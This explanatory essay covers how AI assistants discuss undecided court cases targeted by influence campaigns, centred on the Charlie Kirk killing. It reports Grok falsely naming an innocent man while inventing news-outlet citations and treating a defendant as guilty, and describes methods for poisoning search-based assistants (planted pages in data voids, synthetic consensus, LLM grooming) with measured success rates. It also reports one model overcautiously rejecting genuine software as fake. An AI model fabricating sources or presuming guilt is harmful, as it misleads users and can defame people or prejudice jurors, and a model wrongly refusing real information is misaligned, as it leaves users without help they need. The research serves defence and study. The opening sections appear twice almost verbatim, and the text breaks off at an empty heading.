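# How AI assistants should discuss ongoing court cases targeted by influence campaigns

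## An active case, a coordinated campaign and an AI assistant

People ask AI assistants about undecided court cases. These assistants are chatbots or search tools that use a language model to answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web. Some of what they find about a well-known case comes from organised groups that hide their identity and want the public to take a side. An assistant that repeats this material may influence a future juror or blame an innocent person for a crime. After Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, an assistant accused the wrong man, although the rumour behind that mistake seems to have come from someone seeking advertising money rather than from a propaganda operation.

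### The wrong man in Toronto

Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist who founded the youth organisation Turning Point USA, was shot dead on 10 September 2025 while speaking at Utah Valley University. Police briefly detained a man after the shooting. Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, apparently resembled the detained man, and thousands of posts soon named Mallinson as the killer and described him as a registered Democrat from Utah. One post drew nearly 3 million views, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article for which Mallinson gave an interview.

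Users of the social platform X then asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the story was true. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes one reply that began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and named Mallinson as the alleged suspect, though none of those outlets had reported this.

The rumour appears to have started with an X account called Fox 11 Reno, which had no connection to the Fox station in Nevada and existed to draw traffic to its own phony website. Other users repeated the claim and cited "Fox", which is probably why Grok's reply cited Fox News. The reply's references to CNN and the New York Times have no similar source. Most likely, the model supplied the names of outlets that usually carry news of this kind.

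CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities released his name. Without a total number of posts to compare it with, that count doesn't give an error rate. Other Grok replies called the link to Mallinson unconfirmed or discredited, so two people asking on the same day could get opposite answers. A Google AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, also wrongly described the last person to put a question to Kirk as the FBI's person of interest. Google replied that the vast majority of queries on the topic returned accurate answers, which may well be true but doesn't help the man the summary misidentified.

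A correction can repeat part of the error it corrects. *Incident 1205* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that chatbots named the wrong man, but it still describes him as "Utah Democrat Michael Mallinson".

### Where the case stands

Prosecutors have charged Tyler Robinson, now 23, with seven counts, including aggravated murder, and intend to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty. Judge Tony Graf sent the case to trial on 1 September 2026 (Freeman, 2026, *Judge rules Charlie Kirk murder suspect should stand trial*). On 9 November he reserved 105 court days for the trial, with jury selection to begin on 21 June 2028 and the next hearing on 14 January 2027 (KSL, *Jury trial for Tyler Robinson scheduled to last 105 days*). Ten days later the two sides were arguing over Robinson's request for the material behind a university review of the event's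 security. Prosecutors refused to produce most of it and called the request a "fishing expedition" (KSL, *Prosecutors call Tyler Robinson request for materials used in UVU report*). No court has decided whether Robinson killed Kirk, and none will for at least a year and a half.

A dispute over courtroom cameras has continued throughout the case. The defence argued that slanted reports and online comments about how Robinson looks and behaves in court could bias jurors. In May 2026 Graf refused a general ban. Schoenbaum and Brown (2026), in *Judge won’t ban courtroom cameras in Charlie Kirk murder trial*, report that he still accepted much of the defence's argument, saying that some outlets had used the footage to discuss evidence nobody had presented in court and to "generally vilify the defendant". He had already moved the cameras behind Robinson after a news pool broke his order by showing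 the shackles. In July Utah's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on the camera issue.

The argument over cameras resumed in the autumn, after President Trump wrote that the judge was "doing a terrible job" and was taking forever over "questions that people already know the answer to". The defence cited the post when it asked Graf to bar cameras from the November hearing (The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump’s attack on Utah judge shows why cameras should be banned*, 2026). Lawyers for the media answered that a ban would not stop the commentary and would "only remove a reliable source" (KSL's *Media says banning cameras from Robinson hearing won't stop social media commentating*). KSL published video of the hearing afterwards. Both sides have a point that applies to assistants, because a recording lets anyone check what happened in the room, but an assistant that searches for text will mostly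 find what people wrote about the recording.

### Who decides, and on what

In a criminal case, prosecutors charge a person with an offence on behalf of the state. In Utah, a judge then holds a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show enough evidence to justify a trial. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so Graf's September ruling was not a finding of guilt, though a headline can easily suggest it was. Robinson's case has now reached the next stage, pretrial motions, in which the judge rules on what evidence and which witnesses the jury may hear. At trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides the facts. A conviction leads to a sentence and usually to an appeal. FOX 13 News explains that an interlocutory appeal challenges a ruling before the case has ended. Robinson's lawyers tried this kind of appeal over the cameras.

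A civil case is a dispute between parties, and the usual remedy is money or an order to do or stop doing something. The Kirk killing has also led to a civil case, in which a Utah man sued the commentator Candace Owens in September 2026, alleging that she had falsely accused him of involvement, according to a headline in The Salt Lake Tribune's *When will the Charlie Kirk murder trial begin?* (2026). In the United States, a civil case starts with a written complaint, followed by the defendant's answer and an exchange of evidence, and ends in a settlement, a ruling by the judge or a trial. The claimant generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses is found "liable" rather than "guilty". In many countries, judges decide both civil and criminal cases without a jury.

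Where a jury sits, it is meant to decide on courtroom evidence alone, because only that evidence has been open to challenge by each side. Lawyers can cross-examine witnesses, and a judge can exclude a statement that the police obtained unlawfully or a test that the science does not support. A web page that a juror reads at home skips this process, and the defence may never learn that the juror read it. In Robinson's case, authorities have said that DNA "consistent with" his was on the rifle's trigger, and lawyers expect to argue about the DNA testing methods before trial. An assistant that shortens this to "his DNA was on the gun" gives a possible juror an answer to a question the court has yet to consider. The stakes are higher in a death-penalty case because jurors may also weigh the defendant's character. Graf has pointed to a wider jury pool, detailed questionnaires and close questioning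 of jurors as protections, in a ruling that the conservative site The Post Millennial quoted.

### What makes a campaign

A coordinated influence campaign is an organised effort to shift opinion in which the people behind it, or their links to one another, are hidden. This concealment distinguishes it from ordinary publicity, such as a lawyer's press conference, and from open lobbying. For example, supporters of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, have demonstrated outside the courthouse, and a legal fund for him has collected more than $1.5 million, as Fox News reported in 2026. The people who wrote "Pure evil" about Mallinson were, as far as anyone knows, just angry. Trump's post about the judge also falls outside the definition, because he posted it openly. It may still prejudice a jury pool more than a thousand fake accounts would, so an assistant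 that filters out covert campaigns has dealt with only some of the prejudicial material.

Telling these things apart from the outside is hard. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, proposes that analysts look for several signs at once, such as matching timing, shared web infrastructure and repeated storylines, and test each suspicion against more mundane explanations: ordinary debate, legitimate activism, media reaction or a platform's own amplification. Similar posts are weak evidence, because real movements also repeat themselves. Scala also separates the question of whether a campaign exists from the question of who sponsors it. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), for example, found that its largest coordinated cluster mostly retweeted, and that two of the accounts the cluster amplified most were linked to Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.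 The researchers still would not call the cluster state-sponsored without more evidence.

States run some influence campaigns, and hired operators run others. *ALETHEIA* (2025) draws on a Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 US election. Reddit identified 944 accounts from that campaign, only 335 of which ever posted. In May 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events that it linked to Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm for hire whose operators had posed as locals and local news outlets, largely in African countries. In Lively v. Wayfarer, the actor Blake Lively alleged a covert publicity operation against her.

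Supporters of a defendant can organise in the same way. In April 2025, Reuters reported that fake accounts on X had driven praise of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, after his arrest. He was then in the custody of the International Criminal Court over killings in his war on drugs. The finding came from Cyabra, an Israeli company that analyses social media. It fits the pattern of a supporter network, but identifying an account as fake does not reveal who operates it.

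### How much of the Kirk rumour was foreign?

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, blamed "bots from Russia, China, all over the world" within days of the killing. There is some support for this. *US adversaries stoke Kirk conspiracy theories, researchers warn* (Chopra, 2025) reported that NewsGuard counted 6,200 mentions of Kirk in Russian, Chinese and Iranian official media in the first week. Russian outlets blamed Ukraine, Iranian outlets blamed Israel, and Chinese outlets claimed without basis that Robinson had given money to Trump's 2020 campaign. But the count includes ordinary news, as well as claims that state broadcasters made openly under their own names.

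There is little evidence that any of it reached many Americans. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, found at least one network of Russian bots posting incendiary falsehoods about the shooting, but it failed to gain traction. A video by a commentator for the Russian broadcaster RT got 46,000 views in a week, against more than 780,000 for one an American influencer posted the same day. "It's not the Russians, it's us," Linvill said in Michigan Public's *Foreign influencers are doing their best to spin the Charlie Kirk assassination* (2025). Some months later, Bridgman, Merkley and colleagues (2026) found in *Ripple Effects of the Charlie Kirk Assassination in the Canadian Information Ecosystem* that Russian state-affiliated media had given the killing disproportionate attention. They found no comparable effort by China, which fits poorly with NewsGuard's account,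 and they rated the episode a minor incident for Canada. Russia, China and Iran all denied targeting Americans with disinformation, according to Arab News' *Foreign disinformation about Charlie Kirk’s killing seeks to widen US divisions*.

In the clearest documented contact between a state's storyline and an AI assistant, propagandists unexpectedly used the assistant's output as evidence. Pro-Kremlin sources claimed that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies, and cited as proof a Google AI summary that stated it as fact. NewsGuard searched the database and found no entry for him. However the claim got into the summary, the propagandists could now quote a source with no obvious stake in the war.

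### Inside one answer

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully. It retains a compressed impression of what people wrote up to some date, but no reliable record of who wrote what. A model that finished training in August 2025 contains nothing about Kirk's death. For later events it depends on retrieval, in which the assistant searches for pages and reads them before it writes. Grok draws some of its material from posts on X, which was one of the worst sources in the hours after the shooting.

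Retrieved pages also become outdated. In May 2026 the Associated Press correctly reported that Robinson had not yet entered a plea. An assistant that finds that article today and overlooks its date will misstate his procedural status, even if it quotes the article accurately.

A list of links shows the name of each outlet, often a date, and sometimes a disagreement between headlines. When the assistant writes its answer, it can drop these cues. A reader might have wondered about an account called Fox 11 Reno that until late 2024 used another name and posted only in Spanish, but Grok's reply left out the account and named established news organisations instead. Links to sources restore some of the lost cues if people open them. A list of links can also mislead, because sites like the one behind Fox 11 Reno publish on breaking news to rank high in searches on which little reliable material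 exists (a data void), and several planted pages can look like independent agreement.

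## An active case, a coordinated campaign and an AI assistant

People ask AI assistants about undecided court cases. These assistants are chatbots or search tools that run on language models and answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web. Some of what they find about a well-known case may come from organised groups that hide who they are and want the public to take a side. An assistant that repeats this material may influence a future juror or link an innocent person to a crime. After Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, an assistant named the wrong man, although the rumour behind that mistake seems to have come from someone seeking advertising money rather than from a propaganda operation.

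### The wrong man in Toronto

Kirk, a conservative activist who founded the youth organisation Turning Point USA, was shot dead on 10 September 2025 while speaking at Utah Valley University. Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, apparently looked like a man police briefly detained after the shooting. Thousands of posts soon called Mallinson the killer and a registered Democrat from Utah. One post drew nearly 3 million views, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article for which Mallinson gave an interview.

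X users then asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether the story was true. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes one reply, which began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and named Mallinson as the alleged suspect, though none of those outlets had reported this.

The rumour appears to have started with an X account called Fox 11 Reno, which had no connection to the Fox station in Nevada and apparently existed to draw traffic to its own phony website. Other users repeated the claim and cited "Fox", so the mention of Fox News in Grok's reply probably came from the fake account. The mentions of CNN and the New York Times have no similar source, and most likely the model supplied the names of outlets that usually carry this kind of news.

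CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities released his name. These are only the posts reporters happened to find, and without a total to compare them with, they don't give an error rate. Other Grok replies called the link to Mallinson unconfirmed or discredited, so two people asking about the same rumour could get opposite answers. A Google AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, also wrongly described the last person to put a question to Kirk as the FBI's person of interest. Google replied that the vast majority of queries on the topic returned accurate answers, which may well be true but doesn't help the man its summary misidentified.

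Corrections can preserve part of an error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, records that chatbots identified the wrong man but still contains the phrase "Utah Democrat Michael Mallinson".

### Where the case stands

Prosecutors charged Tyler Robinson, now 23, with seven counts, including aggravated murder, and intend to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty. Judge Tony Graf sent the case to trial on 1 September 2026, Freeman (2026) reported in *Judge rules Charlie Kirk murder suspect should stand trial*. According to KSL's *Jury trial for Tyler Robinson scheduled to last 105 days*, on 9 November Graf reserved 105 days for the trial, with the next hearing on 14 January 2027 and jury selection to begin on 21 June 2028. Ten days later the two sides were arguing over Robinson's request for the material behind a university review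 of the event's security. Prosecutors refused to produce most of it, and KSL's *Prosecutors call Tyler Robinson request for materials used in UVU report* quotes them calling the request a "fishing expedition". No court has decided whether Robinson killed Kirk, and on the current schedule no jury will before the second half of 2028.

A dispute over courtroom cameras has run throughout the case. The defence argued that slanted reports and online comments about how Robinson looks and behaves in court could bias jurors. In May 2026 Graf refused a general ban, but he conceded that some outlets had used the footage to discuss evidence nobody had presented in court and to "generally vilify the defendant". *Judge won’t ban courtroom cameras in Charlie Kirk murder trial* (Schoenbaum and Brown, 2026) also reports that he had moved the cameras behind Robinson after members of a news pool broke his order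 by showing the shackles. In July Utah's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on the issue.

The argument over cameras resumed in the autumn, after President Trump wrote that the judge was "doing a terrible job" and was taking forever over "questions that people already know the answer to". According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump’s attack on Utah judge shows why cameras should be banned* (2026), the defence cited the post when it asked Graf to bar cameras from the November hearing. Lawyers for the media replied that a ban would not stop the commentary and would "only remove a reliable source", according to KSL's *Media says banning cameras from Robinson hearing won't stop social media commentating*. KSL later published video of the hearing. Both sides have a point that applies to assistants. A recording lets anyone check what happened in the room, but an assistant that searches for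 text will mostly find what people wrote about the recording.

### Who decides, and on what

In a criminal case, prosecutors charge a person with an offence on behalf of the state. After Robinson was charged, the judge held a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors had to show enough evidence to justify a trial. That standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the September ruling is not a finding of guilt, though a headline can easily suggest that it is. The case has now reached pretrial motions, in which the judge rules on what evidence and which witnesses the jury may hear. At trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides the facts. A conviction leads to a sentence and often to an appeal. FOX 13 News explains that an interlocutory appeal, which Robinson's lawyers tried over the cameras, challenges a ruling before the case has ended.

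A civil case is a dispute between parties, and the usual remedy is money or an order to do or stop doing something. In September 2026 a Utah man sued the commentator Candace Owens, alleging that she had falsely accused him of involvement in the Kirk killing, according to a headline listed beside The Salt Lake Tribune's *When will the Charlie Kirk murder trial begin?* (2026). In the United States such a case starts with a written complaint, followed by the defendant's answer and an exchange of evidence, and ends in a settlement, a ruling by the judge or a trial. The claimant generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses is found "liable" rather than "guilty". In many countries, judges decide most civil and criminal cases without a jury.

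When a jury sits, it should decide on courtroom evidence alone, because only that evidence has been open to challenge by both sides. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness, and a judge can exclude a statement that the police obtained unlawfully or a test that the science does not support. If a juror reads a web page at home, the defence may never find out and have the chance to challenge it. In Robinson's case, authorities have said that DNA "consistent with" his was on the rifle's trigger, and lawyers expect to argue about the testing methods before trial. An assistant that shortens this to "his DNA was on the gun" presents a question the court has yet to settle as settled to a possible juror. This matters more in a death-penalty case because jurors may also weigh the defendant's character. In a ruling quoted by the partisan site The Post Millennial, Graf pointed to a wider jury pool, detailed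 questionnaires and close questioning of jurors as protections.

### What makes a campaign

A coordinated influence campaign is an organised effort to shift opinion in which the people behind it hide themselves or their links to one another. This concealment distinguishes it from ordinary publicity, such as a lawyer's press conference, and from open lobbying. Supporters of Luigi Mangione, who faced charges over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, lobbied openly. They demonstrated regularly at the courthouse, and a legal fund for him collected more than $1.5 million, as Fox News reported in 2026. The people who wrote "Pure evil" about Mallinson were, as far as anyone knows, just angry and not part of a campaign. Trump's post about the judge also falls outside the definition because he posted it openly. It may still influence a jury pool more than a thousand fake accounts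 would, so an assistant that filters out covert campaigns has dealt with only some of the prejudicial material.

Telling these things apart from the outside is hard. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, proposes that analysts look for several signs at once, such as coordinated timing, reused web infrastructure and converging storylines, and test each suspicion against other explanations, such as ordinary debate, legitimate activism, media reaction and a platform's own amplification. Similar posts are weak evidence, because real movements also produce them. Scala also treats whether a campaign exists and who sponsors it as separate questions. For example, the largest coordinated cluster in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) consisted mostly of retweets, and the accounts it amplified most included two associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali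 Khamenei, but the researchers would not call it state-sponsored without more evidence.

States run some influence campaigns, while others are for hire. *ALETHEIA* (2025) draws on a Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 US election. Reddit identified 944 accounts from that campaign, only 335 of which actively posted. In May 2019, Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events that it linked to Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm whose operators had posed as locals and local news outlets, largely in African countries. In Lively v. Wayfarer, the actor Blake Lively alleged a covert publicity operation against her.

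A defendant's supporters can organise in the same way. In April 2025, Reuters reported a finding by Cyabra, an Israeli company that analyses social media, that fake accounts had driven online praise of Rodrigo Duterte. The former president of the Philippines was then in the custody of the International Criminal Court over killings in his war on drugs. The finding fits a supporter network, but identifying an account as fake does not show who operates it.

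### How much of the Kirk rumour was foreign?

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, blamed "bots from Russia, China, all over the world" within days of the killing. His claim has some support. *US adversaries stoke Kirk conspiracy theories, researchers warn* (Chopra, 2025) reported that NewsGuard counted 6,200 mentions of Kirk in Russian, Chinese and Iranian official media in the first week. Russian outlets blamed Ukraine, Iranian outlets blamed Israel, and Chinese outlets claimed without basis that Robinson had given money to Trump's 2020 campaign. But the count includes ordinary news, and state broadcasters speaking under their own names aren't hiding who they are.

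There is little evidence that any of it reached many Americans. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, said at least one network of Russian bots posted incendiary falsehoods about the shooting but failed to gain traction. A video by a commentator for the Russian broadcaster RT got 46,000 views in a week, while one that an American influencer posted the same day got more than 780,000. "It's not the Russians, it's us," Linvill said in Michigan Public's *Foreign influencers are doing their best to spin the Charlie Kirk assassination* (2025). Looking back months later in *Ripple Effects of the Charlie Kirk Assassination in the Canadian Information Ecosystem*, Bridgman, Merkley and colleagues (2026) found that Russian state-affiliated media had given the killing disproportionate attention. They found no comparable effort by China, which is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's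 account, and they rated the episode a minor incident for Canada. Russia, China and Iran all denied targeting Americans with disinformation, according to Arab News' *Foreign disinformation about Charlie Kirk’s killing seeks to widen US divisions*.

In the clearest documented link between a state's storyline and an AI assistant, pro-Kremlin sources cited AI output as proof of their own claim. They claimed that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies, and pointed to a Google AI summary that presented this as fact. NewsGuard searched the database and found no entry for him. However the claim got into the summary, the propagandists could now quote a source with no obvious stake in the war.

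### Inside one answer

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully. It retains a compressed impression of what people wrote up to some date, without a reliable record of who wrote what. A model that finished training in August 2025 contains nothing about Kirk's death. For later events, it depends on retrieval, in which the assistant searches for pages and reads them before it writes. Grok draws some of its material from posts on X, which was a very unreliable source in the hours after the shooting.

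Retrieved pages also go out of date. In May 2026 the Associated Press reported that Robinson had not yet entered a plea. An assistant that finds that article today and overlooks its date will get his procedural status wrong, even if it quotes the article accurately and the source is good.

The assistant then composes an answer, which can leave out cues that readers get from a list of links: the name of each outlet, often a date, and sometimes a disagreement between headlines. A reader might have wondered about an account called Fox 11 Reno that until late 2024 used another name and posted only in Spanish. Grok's reply left out the account and named established news organisations instead. Links to sources restore some of the lost cues if people open them. But a list of links can also mislead, because sites like the one behind Fox 11 Reno publish on breaking news in order to rank high in searches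 where little reliable material exists (a data void), and several planted pages can look like independent agreement.

People may also trust the composed version more than they should. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre on responsible AI at Penn State, told CBS News that people probably "trust the machine more than they do the random human". The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 put weekly use of chatbots for news at 7% across 48 markets, and at 15% among people under 25. The Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Both surveys are more than a year old and the shares are probably higher now, but even at 9%, a pool of 500 possible jurors would include about 45 people who get news this way.

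Assistants can also correct rumours. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) explores this use. Its fact-checked briefing on the Kirk killing attributes the contents of an alleged note by Robinson to the FBI's director. Grok was less careful in an exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of its conversations on social media. It reasonably replied that no evidence linked Kirk's widow, Erika, to the killing, but added that Robinson "acted alone per investigations, motivated by political differences", which treated him as guilty before his trial.

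A hidden campaign may have shaped the material an assistant reads about an undecided case. When the assistant answers a question about the case, it has to weigh neutrality between the parties, caution about recent claims, and the harm its answer can do to the people involved. These interests can conflict. Refusing to discuss Mallinson would have kept Grok from accusing him, but it would have left the person who asked with only the posts on X. On the evening of the shooting, an assistant could truthfully have answered that the authorities had not named a suspect and that it could find no news organisation that had reported the claim.

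## How planted claims reach an assistant's answer

When a campaign plants a claim online, it can reach an assistant's answer through the model's training text, the pages the assistant retrieves as it answers, or the wording of the question. Retrieval probably matters most for an undecided court case, because the facts are usually newer than the model's training. Outsiders can also check retrieval more easily, since assistants usually link to the pages they relied on, while claims learned in training come without links.

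### Training data

When asked about a subject, a model may repeat a false statement that appears often in its training text and is rarely contradicted there. *Large language model (LLM) grooming* is the deliberate attempt to exploit this by publishing falsehoods in bulk. Some researchers also use the term for flooding the search results that assistants read, which has confused the debate about whether grooming works.

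The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) puts the network's output at about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts it at 6.3 million in 2025. Yet according to NewsGuard, one of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Publishing so much for so few people makes more sense if the target is software. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose fabrications the network has spread, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI", though he had an obvious interest in telling them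 so. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. Because developers use Wikipedia heavily for training, those articles may be another way for the network's claims to reach assistants.

There is better evidence that control of a whole country's press affects models. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government in Chinese and in English, and got more favourable answers in Chinese. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But a national press produces text on every subject for decades, far more than a campaign about one defendant would. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that models may do much better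 on false claims when their training data include fact-checking articles.

In a long case, planted text has time to enter the training data. Before Tyler Robinson's trial begins, developers will probably have trained several new models on text that includes the rumours of September 2025 and their corrections.

### Retrieval and data voids

An assistant that searches the web turns the question into one or more queries and gets back a list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. It opens a few of these pages, uses some of them and cites fewer still. A planted page competes with many better ones on a well-covered subject, but in a data void, where little relevant material exists, it may be most of what the search returns. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described this problem in search engines in 2019.

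A subject can be well covered in one language and barely covered in another. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on pro-China false claims and found that they repeated more of them in Mandarin than in English, because state-sponsored content dominates the Mandarin sources. For a trial that attracts attention abroad, most of the careful reporting may be in the language of the court. Assistants can sometimes find such reporting in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that an assistant had found the only debunking of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish.

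Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how often a claim published on a single page reaches an assistant's answer. They created 56 data voids by inventing harmless claims and publishing one page in support of each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Planted content appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, or 42.3% after excluding the 15 pages on the least visible sites, which never appeared. The visibility of the host site had by far the largest effect, but features meant to make a page more attractive to assistants had no detectable effect.

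Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8%) added any hedge, such as a remark that the claim was unconfirmed. The other 109 made up about 22% of all answers in the experiment, which is perhaps the more useful figure for judging how often an assistant repeats planted content without a warning.

These rates describe what happens once a void exists and someone asks about it, not how often ordinary questions run into one. The researchers treat their result as a lower bound because they used one page per claim, and a real campaign can publish dozens. Results for legal subjects were about the same as for the others. One page described plea bargaining under the invented name "Negotiated Guilt Resolution", and it appeared in five of the nine answers to questions about that phrase.

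### The first hours after an arrest

Guerra and colleagues compared five kinds of void and found that planted pages did best in those created by breaking news, where their odds of success were about 3.6 times the average. When news breaks, people start searching before reliable outlets have much to report, and search engines tend to favour recent pages. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming Antifa and left-wing groups were online before any official information, and searches for the town's name brought them up.

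The hours after an arrest closely fit this description. Police may release little more than a name. Prosecutors often have not filed charges yet, so there is no court document to quote, and the suspect may not have a lawyer to speak for them. But people already want to know about motive, politics and past offences. If the suspect was a private person, a search for the name returns almost nothing from before the arrest, and whoever publishes first supplies most of the results. The false naming of Michael Mallinson spread in such a gap. In countries that restrict reporting after an arrest, careful outlets may also publish less just when searches peak.

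For ethical reasons, though, the researchers attached most of their invented news to trade fairs and conferences, where nobody was rushing to correct the record. The one exception was a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company and the Epstein files, a heavily covered subject, and it appeared in only one of nine answers. One claim is weak evidence, but it's plausible that reporting fills the gaps in a famous case within a day or so, while a gap about an arrest in a small town stays open for weeks. Smaller gaps can also open later in a famous case, for instance when an unknown witness's name starts to circulate before any reporter has explained who the person is.

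### When the campaign writes the question

A campaign can also influence what people type. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi describes members of Evangelical church groups in the United States who were told to look up a tax bill themselves rather than trust mainstream coverage. After mass shootings, conspiracy theorists pushed the term "crisis actors", and people who searched for it found pages those theorists had written. The person asking feels that they are investigating independently, but the phrase they use determines which sources they find.

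Similar search terms can lead to quite different material. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned separate clusters of pages about the same scandal. Something similar could happen if a defendant's supporters coined their own name for the prosecution. A question using that name might lead an assistant to the supporters' pages, while one using the defendant's name led to court reports.

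When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, the share of ChatGPT answers with planted content rose from 28.6% to 39.3%. The share rose less for Gemini and Sonar Pro. A sceptical tone lowered the rate by only a few points, which could be chance, but it did bring more warnings. ChatGPT added one to 54% of the affected answers and Gemini to 29%. Openly conspiratorial questions produced planted content least often, possibly because such wording makes models more cautious, which a bland phrase circulated by a campaign would not do.

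Sometimes the question itself contains the false claim. "Why did he confess?" assumes a confession, and an assistant that starts explaining his reasons has accepted that premise without checking it. Assistants can catch false premises. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six corrected the premise.

### Appearing in an answer and being endorsed by it

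An assistant may cite a planted page to dismiss it, so a page's appearance in an answer doesn't mean the assistant endorses it. Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance as a success, including seven cases where the page appeared only in the list of sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, checking whether the model recommended what the planted pages promoted.

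The researchers gave each of 13 models 308 cases, made up of 44 questions answered once with genuine search results and six more times with fabricated pages among them. They inserted these pages into stored results on their own system, so the success rates leave out the difficulty of getting planted material found. Guerra and colleagues' figures include that difficulty, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. An attack still counted as successful if the model attached a disclaimer to its recommendation, such as advice to consult a professional.

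The most effective technique against Gemini 3 Flash was *synthetic consensus*, in which several planted sources appear to be independent and agree. An institution's brief, a forum thread and a news article all backed the same claim without mentioning one another, and the model endorsed it 72.7% of the time. Across all 13 models, the technique averaged 24.8%, while planted pages that cited each other averaged 37.2%. Hidden instructions to the model almost never worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse suspicious commands, which fake evidence doesn't contain.

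A further experiment on Gemini 3 Flash tested the number of sources separately from repetition. Synthetic consensus succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time with one, two and three distinct planted sources. Showing the model extra copies of a single source made almost no difference, and neither did changing a source's position in the results. So the model discounted obvious duplicates, but it could not reliably tell whether different-looking pages rested on separate evidence. It might well treat three local sites that had rewritten the same anonymous tip about a suspect as three independent sources.

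Planted pages sometimes affected the answer even when the model didn't endorse them. Among the failed attacks that used pages citing each other, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's position. In a criminal case, an answer might similarly avoid calling the defendant guilty but adopt the campaign's account of the motive. A reader checking only for false statements could miss this influence.

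All of these tasks asked for a recommendation of a product, a service or an investment, and none concerned the facts of a trial. Even the "legal" questions, on subjects such as tenant rights and employment, gave advertisers an opportunity to promote a service. Court cases might be easier for assistants in one respect, because official records cover matters such as charges and hearing dates. But they might also be harder. GPT-5.4-mini gave in to only 0.8% of the attacks while searching very little, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it already knew. An assistant would have no such knowledge about a defendant who became known yesterday.

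Telling a model to be careful helped only partly. The researchers instructed three of the models to scrutinise sources and to look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim. The attacks' overall success rate fell for all three, in one case from 17.4% to 6.1%, but synthetic consensus still worked on Gemini 3 Flash 54.5% of the time. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a planted consensus supplies the agreement that the instructions require.

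### Rejecting what is genuine

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main experiment, but in a smaller one it also rejected genuine information. Chen and colleagues asked for help finding add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, in ten situations where a bad choice could do damage. With only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers in all ten, but once the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, it recommended that in all ten as well.

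This was a small probe, and the problem may be particular to OpenClaw, because the same Claude model did not reject anything genuine in 11 similar checks on other software. Still, it shows why a score of 0.0% isn't enough to decide which model is safest. Like a fabrication, an arrest made an hour ago involves an unfamiliar name, has few sources and doesn't appear in the training data. An assistant tuned to suspect all of these features could tell a victim's family that a real arrest was a hoax.

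### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

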